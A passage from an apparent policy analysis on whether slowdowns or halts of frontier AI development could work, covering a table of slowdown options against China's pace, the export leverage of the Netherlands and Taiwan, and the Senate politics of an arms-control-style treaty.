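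| A 60 to 90-day wait before new models help with AI research | Yes | By Lifland's estimates, it delays the main milestones by 2 to 5 months, less than the lead |
| A slowdown of a year or two | Only with a longer lead, or if China depends on copying | China could catch up before it ended |
| A slowdown of many years | No | It needs China's agreement and a way to check it |
| A halt | Only within its own borders | Others could continue unless they agreed to stop or lost access to chips |

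Voters elsewhere have less influence over the pace of AI because their countries have few frontier labs. Dutch and Taiwanese voters are an exception, since their governments can restrict exports from ASML and TSMC. Britain or Canada could set conditions on the models sold to their citizens. But a British halt would hardly slow frontier development unless it stopped Google DeepMind's work in London and Google didn't move that work to California.

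A treaty would still need domestic political support. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting have to approve it, about as many as it takes to override a veto. The Senate approved Reagan's missile treaty by 93 votes to 5, less than four years after he won re-election while opposing the nuclear freeze. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety beyond the hotline, so American voters may not find out whether China would agree to a slowdown until they have a different president. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, and Beijing would have to decide that a slowdown was in its own interest.
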